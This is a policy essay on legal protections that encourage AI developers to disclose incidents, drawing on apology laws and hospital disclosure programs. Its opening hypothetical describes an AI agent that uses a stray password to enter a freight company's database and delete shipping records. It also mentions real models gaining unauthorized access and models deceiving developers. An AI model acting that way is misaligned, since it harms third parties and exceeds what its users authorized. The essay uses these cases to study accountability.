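# Legal protections that encourage AI developers to disclose incidents

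## Why a developer may keep an incident quiet, and what the law can protect

Disclosure protections are legal rules that make it less risky for an organization to report its own failures. American medicine and aviation have had them for decades. Many states prevent a doctor's apology from being used against the doctor in court, and pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers began to propose similar rules for companies that develop AI. These companies often hold the only record of what their systems did, and releasing it can lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

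In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A customer asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from an order list. The agent finds an old password in a file, uses it to enter a freight company's database, and deletes three months of shipping records. The freight company notices the loss but suspects its own latest software update. Only the developer's logs show the agent's commands. Real models have also gained unauthorized access to outside databases, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report.

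The deletion is an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its intended limits. If the freight company's database had rejected the command, the event would still have been an incident, because the agent should not have been in that database. It would also have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses far outnumber disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to hide, because nobody outside the company has a loss to investigate.

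*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) shows that official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes them. The European Union's AI Act counts only harm that has happened. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The loss of three months of shipping records meets none of SB 53's criteria, so the law would let the developer decide whether to report it.

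### Who might hear about it

The developer could disclose the incident to four audiences, each of which needs different information. The freight company that was harmed needs to know the cause so that it can repair its data and ask for compensation. A regulator needs enough detail to decide whether to order a fix or impose a fine. Other developers, whose agents may also pick up stray passwords, need to know the technical mechanism but not the company's name. The public, including customers and investors, wants to know whether the product is safe to rely on.

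A developer can disclose an incident to one audience without disclosing it to others. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored tiered disclosure, with general findings shared widely and sensitive detail shared with trusted technical bodies. Noam Kolt and colleagues propose that reports to other developers omit the reporting developer's identity, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The public usually learns the least. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research by Chincholikar and Chawla, who found that companies' filings with the US securities regulator after AI incidents rarely mention the specific incident.

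Fear of lawsuits affects what a company writes down, even before anyone decides whom to tell about an incident. Drawing on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a frank account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. Many companies therefore collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm". The same problem arose earlier in cybersecurity. In *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) wrote that a business that suspects a breach increasingly calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then coordinates the response. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), they attribute the lawyers' dominance partly to their supposed ability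 to keep the findings confidential. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the result as buried forensic findings and says there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

### Five protections

Suppose the developer writes a four-page report on the deletion. The law could protect that report, or the developer, in five ways.

*Evidence exclusion* is a rule that a statement or report cannot be used as evidence against the party that made it. The freight company's lawyers may read the four pages but may not show them to a jury. They can still sue, and they now know to ask for the logs and the testimony of the engineer who read them. The exclusion helps the developer most when the report admits something that no other evidence would prove.

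*Privilege* goes further because it is a right to withhold a communication from discovery as well as from court. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?* describes two existing versions of this right: attorney-client privilege, for confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice, and the work product doctrine, for material that a party prepares in anticipation of litigation. Neither reliably protects an incident report. Some courts have doubted that forensic reports on data breaches qualify, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, and a company that shows a privileged document to outsiders can lose the privilege. Even if the report is privileged, the logs remain open to discovery.

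*Confidentiality* requires the recipient of a report not to publish it, and lawmakers often add an exemption from public records law. With that exemption, a journalist who asks the regulator for the report won't get it. But a freight company harmed in the incident can still sue and demand the developer's copy.

*Enforcement relief* is a regulator's promise to waive or reduce penalties for a party that reports its own failure. The promise binds only that regulator, so the freight company's lawsuit still goes ahead, with the report in evidence.

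*Liability immunity* means that no court can hold the developer liable for the harm, however strong the proof. The freight company would lose its suit even with the complete logs and a signed confession. Unlike the other protections, immunity leaves the freight company to bear its own loss. The developer may still lose customers, and it can still be fined unless the law rules that out too.

With one protection in force and no other, the position is this:

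| Protection | Can the freight company sue over the deletion? | Can it get the report in discovery? | Can it use the report in court? | Can the regulator fine the developer? | Can the regulator publish the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence exclusion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privilege | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it has a copy |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
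| Enforcement relief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or less | Yes |
| Liability immunity | No | No suit to ask in | No suit to use it in | Yes, unless the law also covers fines | Yes |

Actual statutes combine these protections. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out its protections. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and a company that files one keeps any privilege it already had. Neither the report nor a document created solely to prepare it is subject to discovery or admissible in court. Governments may not penalize the company based on information they obtained only through the report, unless the agency involved lets companies use such reports to meet its own reporting rules.

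The same statute has a subsection headed "Liability protections", but it is narrower than the heading suggests and blocks only lawsuits that rest solely on the act of submitting a report. If Congress copied these terms for AI incidents, the freight company could still sue over the deletion and demand the logs, which the developer did not create for the report. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, which comes from a 2015 cybersecurity law, is broader. It provides that "no cause of action shall lie" against private entities over the monitoring of information systems, so it protects the activity itself.

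Lawmakers can attach conditions to any of these protections, such as prompt and honest reporting. A protection with such conditions is called a *safe harbor*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a model in which a company can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The developer in the freight case might lose such protection by reporting eight months late or by leaving out the password. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better with safe harbors. The size of the improvement depends on what the company expects to happen if it stays silent.

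### The decision in numbers

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the basic rule. Let *r* be the cost of reporting, *s* the cost if the authorities catch a party that stayed silent, and *p* the chance that they do. A party that cares only about the expected cost reports when

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

Kaplow and Shavell had official penalties in mind, but the comparison works equally well with lawsuits and lost business included. The figures here are invented. If the developer discloses the deletion, it faces a 60% chance of paying the freight company $10 million, or $6 million on average, plus $3 million in penalties and lost business, for an average total of $9 million. If it conceals the deletion and the truth comes out, it loses $20 million, because courts and customers punish the concealment as well. If the truth never comes out, it loses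 nothing.

Legal protections reduce the expected cost of disclosure to $6 million. An evidence exclusion makes the freight company's case a little harder to prove, which cuts the chance of the payout to 50% and its expected cost to $5 million. Enforcement relief and confidentiality reduce penalties and lost business to $1 million.

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of concealing | Choice without protection (disclosure costs $9m) | Choice with protection (disclosure costs $6m) |
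|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4m | Conceal | Conceal |
| 40% | $8m | Conceal | Disclose |
| 50% | $10m | Disclose | Disclose |

Protection changes the developer's choice only when the chance of discovery is between 30% and 45%, where concealment costs between $6 million and $9 million. Below that range, concealment is cheaper than disclosure even with protection. Above it, the developer would have disclosed anyway, and protection only saves it $3 million. The more the law reduces the cost of disclosure, the wider this range becomes.

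Whether protection helps the freight company also depends on the chance of discovery. If discovery always leads to the full $10 million payout, then at a 40% chance an unprotected developer stays silent and the freight company's expected payout is $4 million. Protection leads the developer to disclose and raises that to $5 million. At 50%, the developer would disclose even without protection, so protection only lowers the freight company's expected payout from $6 million to $5 million. Immunity for developers that disclose would considerably widen the range in which protection leads to disclosure, since disclosing would cost only the original $3 million and would be worthwhile from a 15% chance of discovery upward. The freight company would then learn exactly what happened to its records but receive no money.

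Developers have little incentive to disclose near misses. Disclosing one carries no risk of a payout, but there is almost no chance that anyone will discover it otherwise, so a developer can expect to lose almost nothing by staying quiet. Even modest embarrassment is then enough to discourage disclosure. To get developers to report near misses voluntarily, a law would have to remove nearly every disadvantage of reporting or attach some reward to it.

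Real companies do not know *p* precisely, and their managers may care more about this quarter than about a lawsuit three years off. Still, there is evidence that both sides of the inequality matter. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces sanctions for companies that report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study did not assign protection at random, so it cannot settle how much of the difference the immunity caused. Surveys also suggest that protection encourages reporting, but they are weaker evidence because they record intentions. In one that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law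 shielded the reports from discovery.

Reduced penalties for reporting can also affect how careful a company is in the first place. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research indicating that leniency deters wrongdoing up to a point and encourages it beyond that.

### Protection for employees is a different thing

Whistleblower law protects the person who reports from retaliation by their employer. If an engineer at the developer took the logs to a state attorney general, a whistleblower law that covered the report would forbid the developer to fire the engineer for it. The law would not protect the developer from the freight company's lawsuit or any fine. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, is to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers.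 *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two other federal proposals that contained similar protections by the summer of 2026, an amendment to the annual defense bill and a draft called the Great American AI Act. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large developer.

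Whistleblower law raises the chance of discovery, while disclosure protection lowers the cost of coming forward, and the two can work together. Suppose whistleblower law raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 35%, so that concealment costs the developer $7 million on average. Without disclosure protection, disclosure costs $9 million, so the developer still stays silent. With protection, disclosure costs $6 million and the developer reports, though neither law would have been enough alone.

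### Litigation, learning and trust

Experience in medicine, aviation and AI suggests judging a protection by three outcomes rather than by the number of reports alone. The first is litigation, meaning whether organizations that disclose face more or fewer claims and how much they pay. The invented 60% and 50% represent this outcome, and hospitals and insurers have real data on it. The second is learning, which is harder to measure. A report has to reach someone who can prevent the next failure, with enough detail to act on, and that person has to act. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems seldom achieve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects to be fined for its candor will withhold the useful details. The third is trust among the people who receive the disclosure. The freight company may think better of a developer that calls the next morning, or, knowing that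 the law shields the apology, it may wonder what the logs would show.

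## Laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court

An *apology law* bars a plaintiff from using a defendant's apology as evidence. Most American states have passed one, usually for doctors, and economists have compared malpractice claims in those states before and after the laws took effect.

A plaintiff's lawyer can ordinarily repeat the defendant's own words to the jury as an admission. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019) quotes the official comment on Tennessee's rule, which gives "I am sorry that you have suffered so much from the accident" as an example of a statement the rule keeps out of court. Without the rule, a court might well admit even this expression of sympathy, so a defense lawyer may advise the client not to say it.

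### What each kind of law keeps out

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'm so sorry you're going through this, and I should have caught the tumor on your March scan." The sentence starts with sympathy and ends with an admission of fault.

Virginia has what researchers call a partial apology law. It covers statements of sympathy, commiseration and condolence, along with the apologies that accompany them, but expressly leaves any "statement of fault" admissible. Connecticut's full apology law, reproduced in *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), excludes from evidence "any and all statements, affirmations, gestures or conduct expressing apology, fault, sympathy" and similar sentiments, if a health care provider makes them to the patient, a relative or a representative. Georgia's full law also covers admissions of "mistake" or "error".

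| Can the patient's lawyer put this before the jury? | No apology law | Virginia | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry you're going through this" | Yes | No | No |
| "I should have caught the tumor on your March scan" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The March scan itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another radiologist's opinion of the scan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even in Connecticut, the law excludes only the doctor's statement. The patient can still prove the underlying facts, and the patient's lawyer can question the doctor under oath about the scan. The statute also covers only statements made to the patient's side, so an email admitting the mistake to a colleague would need protection from some other rule.

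### How the laws spread, and why

Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986 and Texas the second in 1999. By 2019, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had apology laws, according to *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, *Stanford Law Review*, 2019). Senators Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama proposed a federal version in 2005, but it failed.

Virginia's model is far more common than Connecticut's. McMichael counts only five full laws, the first in Colorado in 2003, though other researchers have counted as many as eight because the wording is not always clear. Most of the laws apply only to health care. Ho and Liu list six states with laws that also apply outside medicine: California, Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Texas and Washington. They classify all six laws as partial, so these laws would not protect a company that admitted fault.

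The theory behind the laws is that doctors would like to apologize but fear that the apology will be used against them in court. Ho and Liu cite a survey of hospital risk managers in which 92% said they would respond to a mistake with an explanation, 68% would include an apology and only 33% would accept responsibility. Doctors' silence makes patients angry, and some sue because of it. In a well-known study of families who filed malpractice claims, which McMichael describes, 24% said they had filed when they realized that their doctors had not been completely honest. The same share said they needed money for the injured patient's care. Lawmakers hoped that if doctors no longer feared apologizing, they would do it, patients would be less angry, and fewer would sue or hold out for a large settlement.

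McMichael argues that apology laws are a kind of tort reform, meaning laws that limit what injured people can recover, even though they formally change only the rules of evidence. Legislators have mostly justified them by promising fewer claims and faster settlements, and have said little about healing or reconciliation. They have also limited most of these laws to malpractice, as they have with some other tort reforms. But unlike a cap on damages, which lowers payouts whatever the doctor does, an apology law can work only if the doctor apologizes and the apology makes the patient less inclined to sue.

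### Evidence from payments

Ho and Liu were the first economists to measure how these laws affect litigation. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database to which every malpractice payment made by or for a licensed practitioner must be reported. Their sample had 225,319 payments for incidents since 1991.

Ho and Liu used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in states that passed a law with the change in states that did not. Suppose paid claims fall from 200 to 170 a year in a state that passes an apology law, and from 200 to 190 in a neighboring state without one. The method subtracts the neighbor's drop of 10 from the first state's drop of 30 and attributes the remaining 20 to the law. That is correct only if the first state would have followed the same path as its neighbor without the law, and if nothing else changed there at the same time.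 Ho and Liu controlled for other malpractice reforms. They also checked that the effects did not begin before the laws did, and that assigning laws to states at random produced no effect.

States that passed apology laws had 14–15% more paid claims than they would otherwise have had, and total payments rose by 20–27%. Ho and Liu attribute these increases to the timing of settlements. The average claim took nearly four years to resolve, most of the laws dated from 2003 to 2006, and the data ended in 2009. If a law led insurers to settle faster, more claims would reach the database before the cutoff, even if the number of patients suing stayed the same or fell.

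Two patterns support this reading. First, when Ho and Liu looked only at the four states that had passed laws before 2002, and counted only incidents from before 2001, which had had about eight years to be resolved, the increase disappeared. Second, paid claims for insignificant injuries, which usually settle quickly, fell by about 17%, while the whole increase came from deaths and major permanent injuries, which usually take longest to settle.

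For those severe cases, a settlement in any given year was about 19% more likely under an apology law, and the average payment was $55,000 to $73,000 (14–17%) lower. In a companion paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu put the reduction across all paid claims at $32,342, or 12.8%.

The evidence that apology laws speed up settlement is decent, but the evidence that they reduce lawsuits in the long run is much weaker, because it depends on four states that adopted them early and on minor injuries. The estimate of faster settlement also covers only cases that had ended by 2009, so it leaves out slow cases, such as one from 2006 that was still open. Ho and Liu tried a statistical model that corrects for this, but it did not converge.

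### Evidence from claims

McMichael and colleagues had better data on fewer doctors. A large malpractice insurer gave them eight years of records covering about 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty. They agreed not to name the insurer or the specialty, but the specialty includes both doctors who regularly operate and doctors who mainly see patients in an office.

*Sorry is Never Enough* (2016), a draft of the article, describes what the insurer's files contained. A "suit" was a lawsuit, whether or not the patient won anything. A "claim" was a demand for compensation that ended without a lawsuit. An "incident" was a doctor's report to the insurer of possible malpractice when no patient had asked for money. The researchers left incidents out because doctors chose whether to report them. More than half of the demands in the files ended without payment, so the federal database would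 have missed those demands.

A Vanderbilt University release on Newswise gives the main numbers. The study covered about 9,000 doctors over eight years, and about 4% of them faced a claim. Roughly two-thirds of claims went to court. Apology laws did not change the number of claims against surgeons or the share that ended in court. For non-surgeons, the number of claims did not change either, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and payouts more than doubled. The American Judges Association's *Is Sorry Enough?* (2017) quotes a draft in which the researchers conclude that injured patients "simply substitute lawsuits for non-suit claims".

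The payout figure deserves some caution. If 4% of 9,000 doctors faced a claim, that is only about 360 doctors, some of them surgeons, so a few very large settlements could change the average a lot. The rise in lawsuits is less sensitive to large settlements because each case counts once, regardless of its payout.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each dataset leaves out. Suppose an apology law leads ten more patients to sue and all ten lose. The insurer's files would include the ten extra lawsuits and the cost of defending them. The federal database would include none of them, because it contains only payments. It also leaves out claims that are still open.

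The federal database also misses some payments. If a hospital settles in its own name, the doctor's name can be left out of the record. Ho and Liu cite a comparison with California and New York records that found about 20% of cases missing for this reason. The comparison found no sign that the missing cases differed from the rest, so the gap may not bias the results much. According to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability*, the insurer's files included payments that the parties had structured to avoid the reporting requirement.

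Ho and Liu also studied payments from every kind of practitioner, including dentists, who accounted for 13% of the cases in the companion paper, while McMichael and colleagues studied one specialty. An apology law could lower the average payment nationally and still raise it for the office doctors in that specialty.

Insurance premiums are a third way to measure the effect of these laws, because they reflect everything an insurer expects to spend, including the cost of defending claims that fail. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) examined 19 years of premiums in three specialties and found that apology laws raised them by 10–16%. The increase was about $5,000 a year for a general surgeon, $1,700 for an internist and $7,200 for an obstetrician.

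Ho and Liu had also looked at premiums and found almost no significant effect. But their premium data ended in 2005, and 23 of the 36 laws on their list passed in that year or later. They noted that premiums are highly regulated and so slow to respond, and that they often stayed the same from year to year. The 2021 result is therefore the better guide. It isn't fully independent of the insurer study, since McMichael worked on both, but it uses different data and covers other specialties.

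The studies give lawmakers little reason to expect an apology law to reduce litigation, because the more complete data show either no effect or an increase. Whether that counts as failure depends on the goal. If the additional payments went to patients whom a doctor had really harmed, the laws helped those patients get compensation they would otherwise have missed. McMichael drew a similar distinction in *Apology Not Accepted*, telling Commins (2019) that the study judged the laws by the legislatures' own aim of reducing litigation.

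### How an apology can lead to a lawsuit

McMichael and Viscusi both explain the non-surgeon result by what the patient learns from the apology. For the missed tumor, it would go like this:

1. The patient's cancer has spread. She does not know whether it grew unusually fast or somebody missed it.
2. Her doctor, who knows about the apology law, tells her that he should have caught it in March.
3. She now knows that there was an error, and which scan to ask for.
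4. Her lawyer obtains the scan and hires another radiologist, who sees the tumor on it.
5. At trial, the scan and the radiologist prove the case. The jury never hears the apology, and the lawyer doesn't need it.

Excluding an admission of fault from court does not help a doctor whose patient has already heard it. McMichael told Commins that such patients "get better evidence, because their beliefs are confirmed on the front end", so they stay in the case longer and settle for more. In many states, the doctor would also be wrong to expect the exclusion, because partial apology laws protect only the expression of sympathy and let the jury hear the admission. Even the expression of sympathy might make a patient wonder what the doctor was sorry about.

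The freight company in the earlier example is in much the same position as this patient, since it would learn from the developer's call whom to sue and which logs to demand.

If this explanation is right, apology laws should have little effect on claims against surgeons, which is what McMichael and colleagues found. A patient who finds out that a surgeon left a sponge inside her already knows that something went wrong, so she learns nothing new from an apology.

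Other results fit this explanation less well. If apologies alerted patients who would never have suspected an error, the total number of claims against non-surgeons should have risen, but it did not. The apologies seem to have made existing disputes more serious, perhaps because patients who already had suspicions became sure. The premium study also fits poorly, because general surgeons' premiums rose along with everyone else's. This does not refute the explanation, since surgeons also make mistakes that patients can't see, such as errors in diagnosis, but it means that whether a doctor is a surgeon is only a rough proxy for what patients know. Ho and Liu's companion paper found some of the larger reductions in payments in cases of failure to diagnose, where patients usually know least and the explanation predicts that payments would rise.

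Varela (2021), in *Why do apology laws fail*, offers a rival explanation, that legal protection makes apologies less convincing. In Varela's model, an apology is risky before the law passes because an unforgiving patient can use it in court, so only doctors who value the relationship enough apologize. Guilty doctors who do not care keep quiet, and nobody can tell them apart from innocent ones. An apology is therefore good evidence of sincerity, and patients who want to repair the relationship accept it and settle. Once the law removes the risk, insincere doctors apologize too. Patients can no longer tell who means it, so more of them reject the apology and go to court.

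The legal scholar Lee Taft made a moral version of this argument in 2000, as McMichael recounts. Taft argued that an apology has moral force because the person making it accepts the consequences, so a law that removes the consequences also removes that force.

Varela's model also predicts a difference between surgeons and non-surgeons, but for a different reason: apology laws backfire where both sides have the most to gain from repairing the relationship. Non-surgeons often treat the same patients for years, while a surgeon may see a patient for only one operation. The difference between surgeons and non-surgeons therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The unchanged number of claims fits Varela's model rather well, because the model is about patients who already have a grievance and refuse to settle it.

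Which explanation is right matters for anyone drafting a new law. If the problem is that patients learn of errors, a law that leads doctors to explain errors more frankly will produce more claims, many of them justified. If the problem is that apologies mean less when doctors risk little by making them, a fuller apology that demands more of the doctor might help. The Vanderbilt release leans toward the second view, suggesting that laws protecting an explanation of what went wrong, combined with training, could do better than laws that protect sympathy alone. The available data are too limited to show much about this. Ho and Liu found no statistically significant difference between full and partial laws, but there were so few full laws that they could easily have missed one.

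### Whether the laws make doctors more candid

Neither of the main studies observed apologies. Both link a change in the law to a change in litigation and infer what doctors said to patients. Ho and Liu assume that doctors apologize more once the law protects them, and they report in the companion paper that they could find no figures on how often doctors apologized before and after the laws passed. The insurer's files that McMichael and colleagues used recorded demands, lawsuits and payments, but not what doctors told their patients.

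So it isn't known whether apology laws increase candor. The changes in litigation suggest that doctors changed what they said to patients, but the laws could affect cases even if doctors said the same things as before, because some plaintiffs would lose evidence. That would weaken their claims, which could explain the lower payments Ho and Liu found, but not why non-surgeons faced more lawsuits.

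The response may well have been small. Malpractice insurance already pays most of what a doctor owes a patient. According to McMichael, the harms it doesn't cover are damage to reputation, stress, and time away from the practice. An apology law doesn't prevent these if the patient sues anyway. And if apologizing makes a lawsuit more likely, doctors who followed the earlier rule, disclosing only when they expected it to leave them better off than silence, would often keep quiet. Doctors who apologize anyway either overestimate the protection or act on conscience.

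*The Failure of "Sorry"* comes closest to providing evidence on doctors' behavior. McMichael reasoned that if apology laws made doctors feel safer, they should practice less *defensive medicine*, meaning tests and treatments given mainly to avoid lawsuits. The data covered more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had led doctors to use fewer intensive treatments on such patients, but apology laws did not. Patients stayed in the hospital longer where apology laws applied, and there was some evidence that more of them died, so the longer stays did not seem to help. McMichael interprets this as a sign that doctors felt more exposed to lawsuits. The results at least make it harder to believe that the laws reassured doctors, although longer stays can have many causes and the data don't show what doctors told patients.

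Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by asking patients who had suffered a known complication, in states with and without a new law, what their doctors had told them. The incidents that McMichael and colleagues set aside might also help show whether doctors became more willing to report errors to their insurers, though not whether they became more willing to tell their patients. Some hospitals that train doctors in how and when to apologize have fewer lawsuits, but they make much broader changes than a law that only keeps apologies out of evidence.

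### Broader laws in other countries

Several other countries protect apologies by organizations as well as by doctors. Australian states began passing such laws in 2002 and Canadian provinces in 2006. According to Varela, many of these acts apply to any kind of civil liability and protect an apology even if it admits fault. The Canadian and Hong Kong laws also stop insurers from using an apology to void a customer's coverage, a threat that had kept some insured people silent. Varela describes Hong Kong's 2017 ordinance as perhaps the most ambitious and Scotland's 2016 act as much more modest. A company in Hong Kong that told a customer "our software deleted your records" would thus have protection that most American doctors lack. However, the litigation results that Varela tries to explain with a model all come from American malpractice cases, so they cannot show whether the broader laws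 have led companies to admit more, or what happened to the companies that did.

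## Hospital programs that disclose errors and offer compensation

In a *communication-and-resolution program* (CRP), a hospital commits to telling patients when their care has harmed them, investigating, explaining what it finds, and offering compensation if the care was at fault. A hospital can start one without a change in the law. More than 200 American hospitals and health care organizations had started one by 2019, according to law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

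Communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs) replace an older practice that malpractice experts call "deny, delay, and defend". Under the older practice, a defense lawyer tells the doctor not to discuss the injury with colleagues, the hospital or the patient (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023, *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*).

### One injury from report to settlement

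Suppose the patient whose doctor missed a tumor on her March scan goes to a hospital with a communication and resolution program (CRP). This example uses the timetable of Erlanger Health System in Chattanooga, Tennessee, as described in Patient Safety Solutions' *More Support for Communication and Resolution Programs* (2018).

A patient's scan in September shows a large tumor. Her doctor sees the tumor on her March scan too and reports this to the hospital's risk managers, the staff who handle injuries and claims.

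The risk managers invite the patient to a first meeting, mainly to listen to her. She can bring relatives and a lawyer, and the hospital encourages the doctor to come. She describes what the delay has done to her and asks whether anyone could have seen the tumor in March. The risk managers explain the process, but they can't answer her question yet.

The hospital's reviewers then investigate whether the doctor met the *standard of care*, meaning the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given. A tumor that looks obvious in September, when everyone knows where to look, may have been nearly invisible in March, so the miss alone doesn't prove the doctor was at fault.

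A week to a month after the first meeting, the risk managers meet the patient again and tell her everything they have found except privileged material, such as internal reviews. They try to reconcile the hospital's account with hers and agree to look into anything still unclear.

If a competent doctor would have caught the tumor, the hospital admits the error, apologizes to the patient and commits to changing its procedures. If she asks for money, the risk managers ask her to break down the amount, and a claims committee decides what to offer. At a third meeting, no more than 90 days after the first contact, the hospital presents the offer and explains the safety change, which might be a second reading of every scan of that type. The patient can then accept the offer and sign a settlement, try mediation, or sue.

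If most competent doctors would also have missed the tumor, the hospital explains why and declines to pay. The patient can still sue, but the hospital will fight the case.

The steps are slightly different at the Massachusetts hospitals that Engstrom describes, where a finding of negligence goes first to the hospital's insurer. The hospital waits for the insurer's review before meeting the patient to discuss an apology, a waiver of her bills or a payment.

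### Why a hospital would pay before anyone sues

An apology law keeps a doctor's apology from the jury, but the patient must still prove her case. A CRP hospital has much less need to keep anything from a jury, because it has already admitted fault to the patient and offered her money. If she accepts, there will be no trial. An apology law may still make doctors more willing to speak when they meet with patients, and privilege still protects the hospital's internal reviews if the talks fail, but the program does not depend on either protection.

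The hospital hopes to spend less than it would on a lawsuit. Suppose, using invented figures, that if the patient sued over the tumor, the hospital would spend $100,000 on its defense and then pay her $300,000. Her lawyer would take a third, leaving her $200,000. If the hospital instead offers $250,000 within three months and she accepts without hiring a lawyer, she gets $50,000 more and the hospital saves $150,000.

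But the hospital makes similar offers to patients who would never have sued, and each accepted offer costs it $250,000 that it could have kept by saying nothing. Engstrom reports that only 2–3% of people hurt by medical error ever seek compensation, even informally. Out of 100 such patients, perhaps three would have made a claim. Even if all three would have sued, settling early with them saves the hospital only $450,000, so the program loses money if just two of the other 97 accept $250,000 each.

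This kind of reasoning led Studdert, Mello and colleagues to call disclosure "an improbable risk management strategy" in the title of a 2007 article. They modeled its effects and concluded that it might well increase liability costs. At the time, almost nobody had data from a real program to check the prediction against.

### Lexington and Michigan

The model for these programs came from the Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Kraman and Hamm, who worked there, described its policy in 1999 as "extreme honesty". Nine years after the program began, the hospital had gone from the top quarter of its peer group in total malpractice payments to the bottom quarter. Few other hospitals copied it. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) suggests this was because Lexington seemed a special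 case. Its patients were mostly veterans, and a federal statute governed their claims, so they had to sue the government rather than the doctor.

The University of Michigan Health System was closer to an ordinary hospital. In July 2001 it began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation of a malpractice claim, new or already open, found an error. When it found no error, it explained its reasons and defended the case. By February 2003 it had fully integrated the program with its patient safety work and was looking for injuries itself instead of waiting for claims.

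Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before and after the change, using 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. They counted each hospital discharge or outpatient visit as a patient encounter.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Claims without a lawsuit per 100,000 patient encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 |
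| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims that ended in payment, per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue. Legal costs fell by 61%, although a larger risk management budget offset part of that saving.

Most of the improvement was in lawsuits. The drop in other claims was small enough to be chance, and their average cost did not change. The share of new claims that became lawsuits fell from about 30% before the program to about 17% afterward. Apology laws seem to have had the opposite effect on non-surgeons, whose patients made as many claims as before but took more of them to court. A plausible reason is that a patient who hears an apology under such a law learns about the error but receives no offer, while a CRP patient learns about the error and receives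 an offer at about the same time.

Kachalia and colleagues counted any request for compensation as a claim, including those that began when the hospital told a patient about an error. A program that uncovers more errors should therefore increase the number of claims, which makes the fall more impressive.

### What a before-and-after study can't show

The Michigan figures cannot show that the program caused the change, because they lack a comparison group like the one Ho and Liu had for apology laws. If lawsuits were also falling at similar hospitals without a program, part of Michigan's drop would have happened anyway.

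In 1994 Michigan had capped damages for pain and suffering, set stricter requirements for expert witnesses, and made patients give six months' notice before suing. These changes gave reason to expect a decline in claims, and claims against doctors across the state did fall between 2000 and 2007. The notice period also gives hospitals time to investigate and make an offer before a suit begins, so the program may have worked better in Michigan than it would elsewhere.

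The timing suggests that the program helped reduce claims. The health system's claim rate was flat from 1995 until mid-2001, several years after the state reforms, and then began to fall. Its actuaries had expected the rate to stay flat through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25% lower, and total costs between 2003 and 2008 were about 39% below their prediction. This comparison is weaker than one with other hospitals, because the actuaries could not have foreseen a statewide decline.

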